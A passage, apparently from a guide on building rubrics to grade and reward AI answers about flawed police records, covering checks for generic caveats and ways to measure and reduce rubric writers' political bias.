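Caveats written in words need a separate check. A tester can move each one into an answer about a different office and ask a reader whether it still fits. For example, "Officers entered 18 of 100 burglaries as thefts" would be false about the second office, while "figures may be incomplete" would fit both. The rubric can give credit only for caveats specific to one office, and deduct points for a warning about an office whose records are accurate.

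Rubric writers' politics may affect the rubrics they write. A criminologist who has spent years documenting police misconduct and a retired police inspector could reasonably disagree about how much doubt a good answer should express. Choosing only one of them to write the rubric would train that person's view into a model that millions of people use. No published work appears to measure the size of this effect for official records.

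Part of the remedy is to score the estimate with the simulation and use the rubric only for the explanation. The rubric's criteria should name evidence and leave out conclusions. Both experts could apply "States that the audit found burglaries entered as thefts" in the same way, but they could not do this with "acknowledges that police manipulate statistics."

The developer can then measure the remaining bias by having both experts mark the same set of answers. Half the answers describe an office that undercounts police violence, and half describe an office that undercounts attacks on police officers. The recording flaws and the quality of the reasoning are the same in both halves. If the criminologist gives higher marks to one half and the inspector to the other, their politics are affecting the marks, and the developer should rewrite the criteria on which they differ most before using the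 rubric as a reward.
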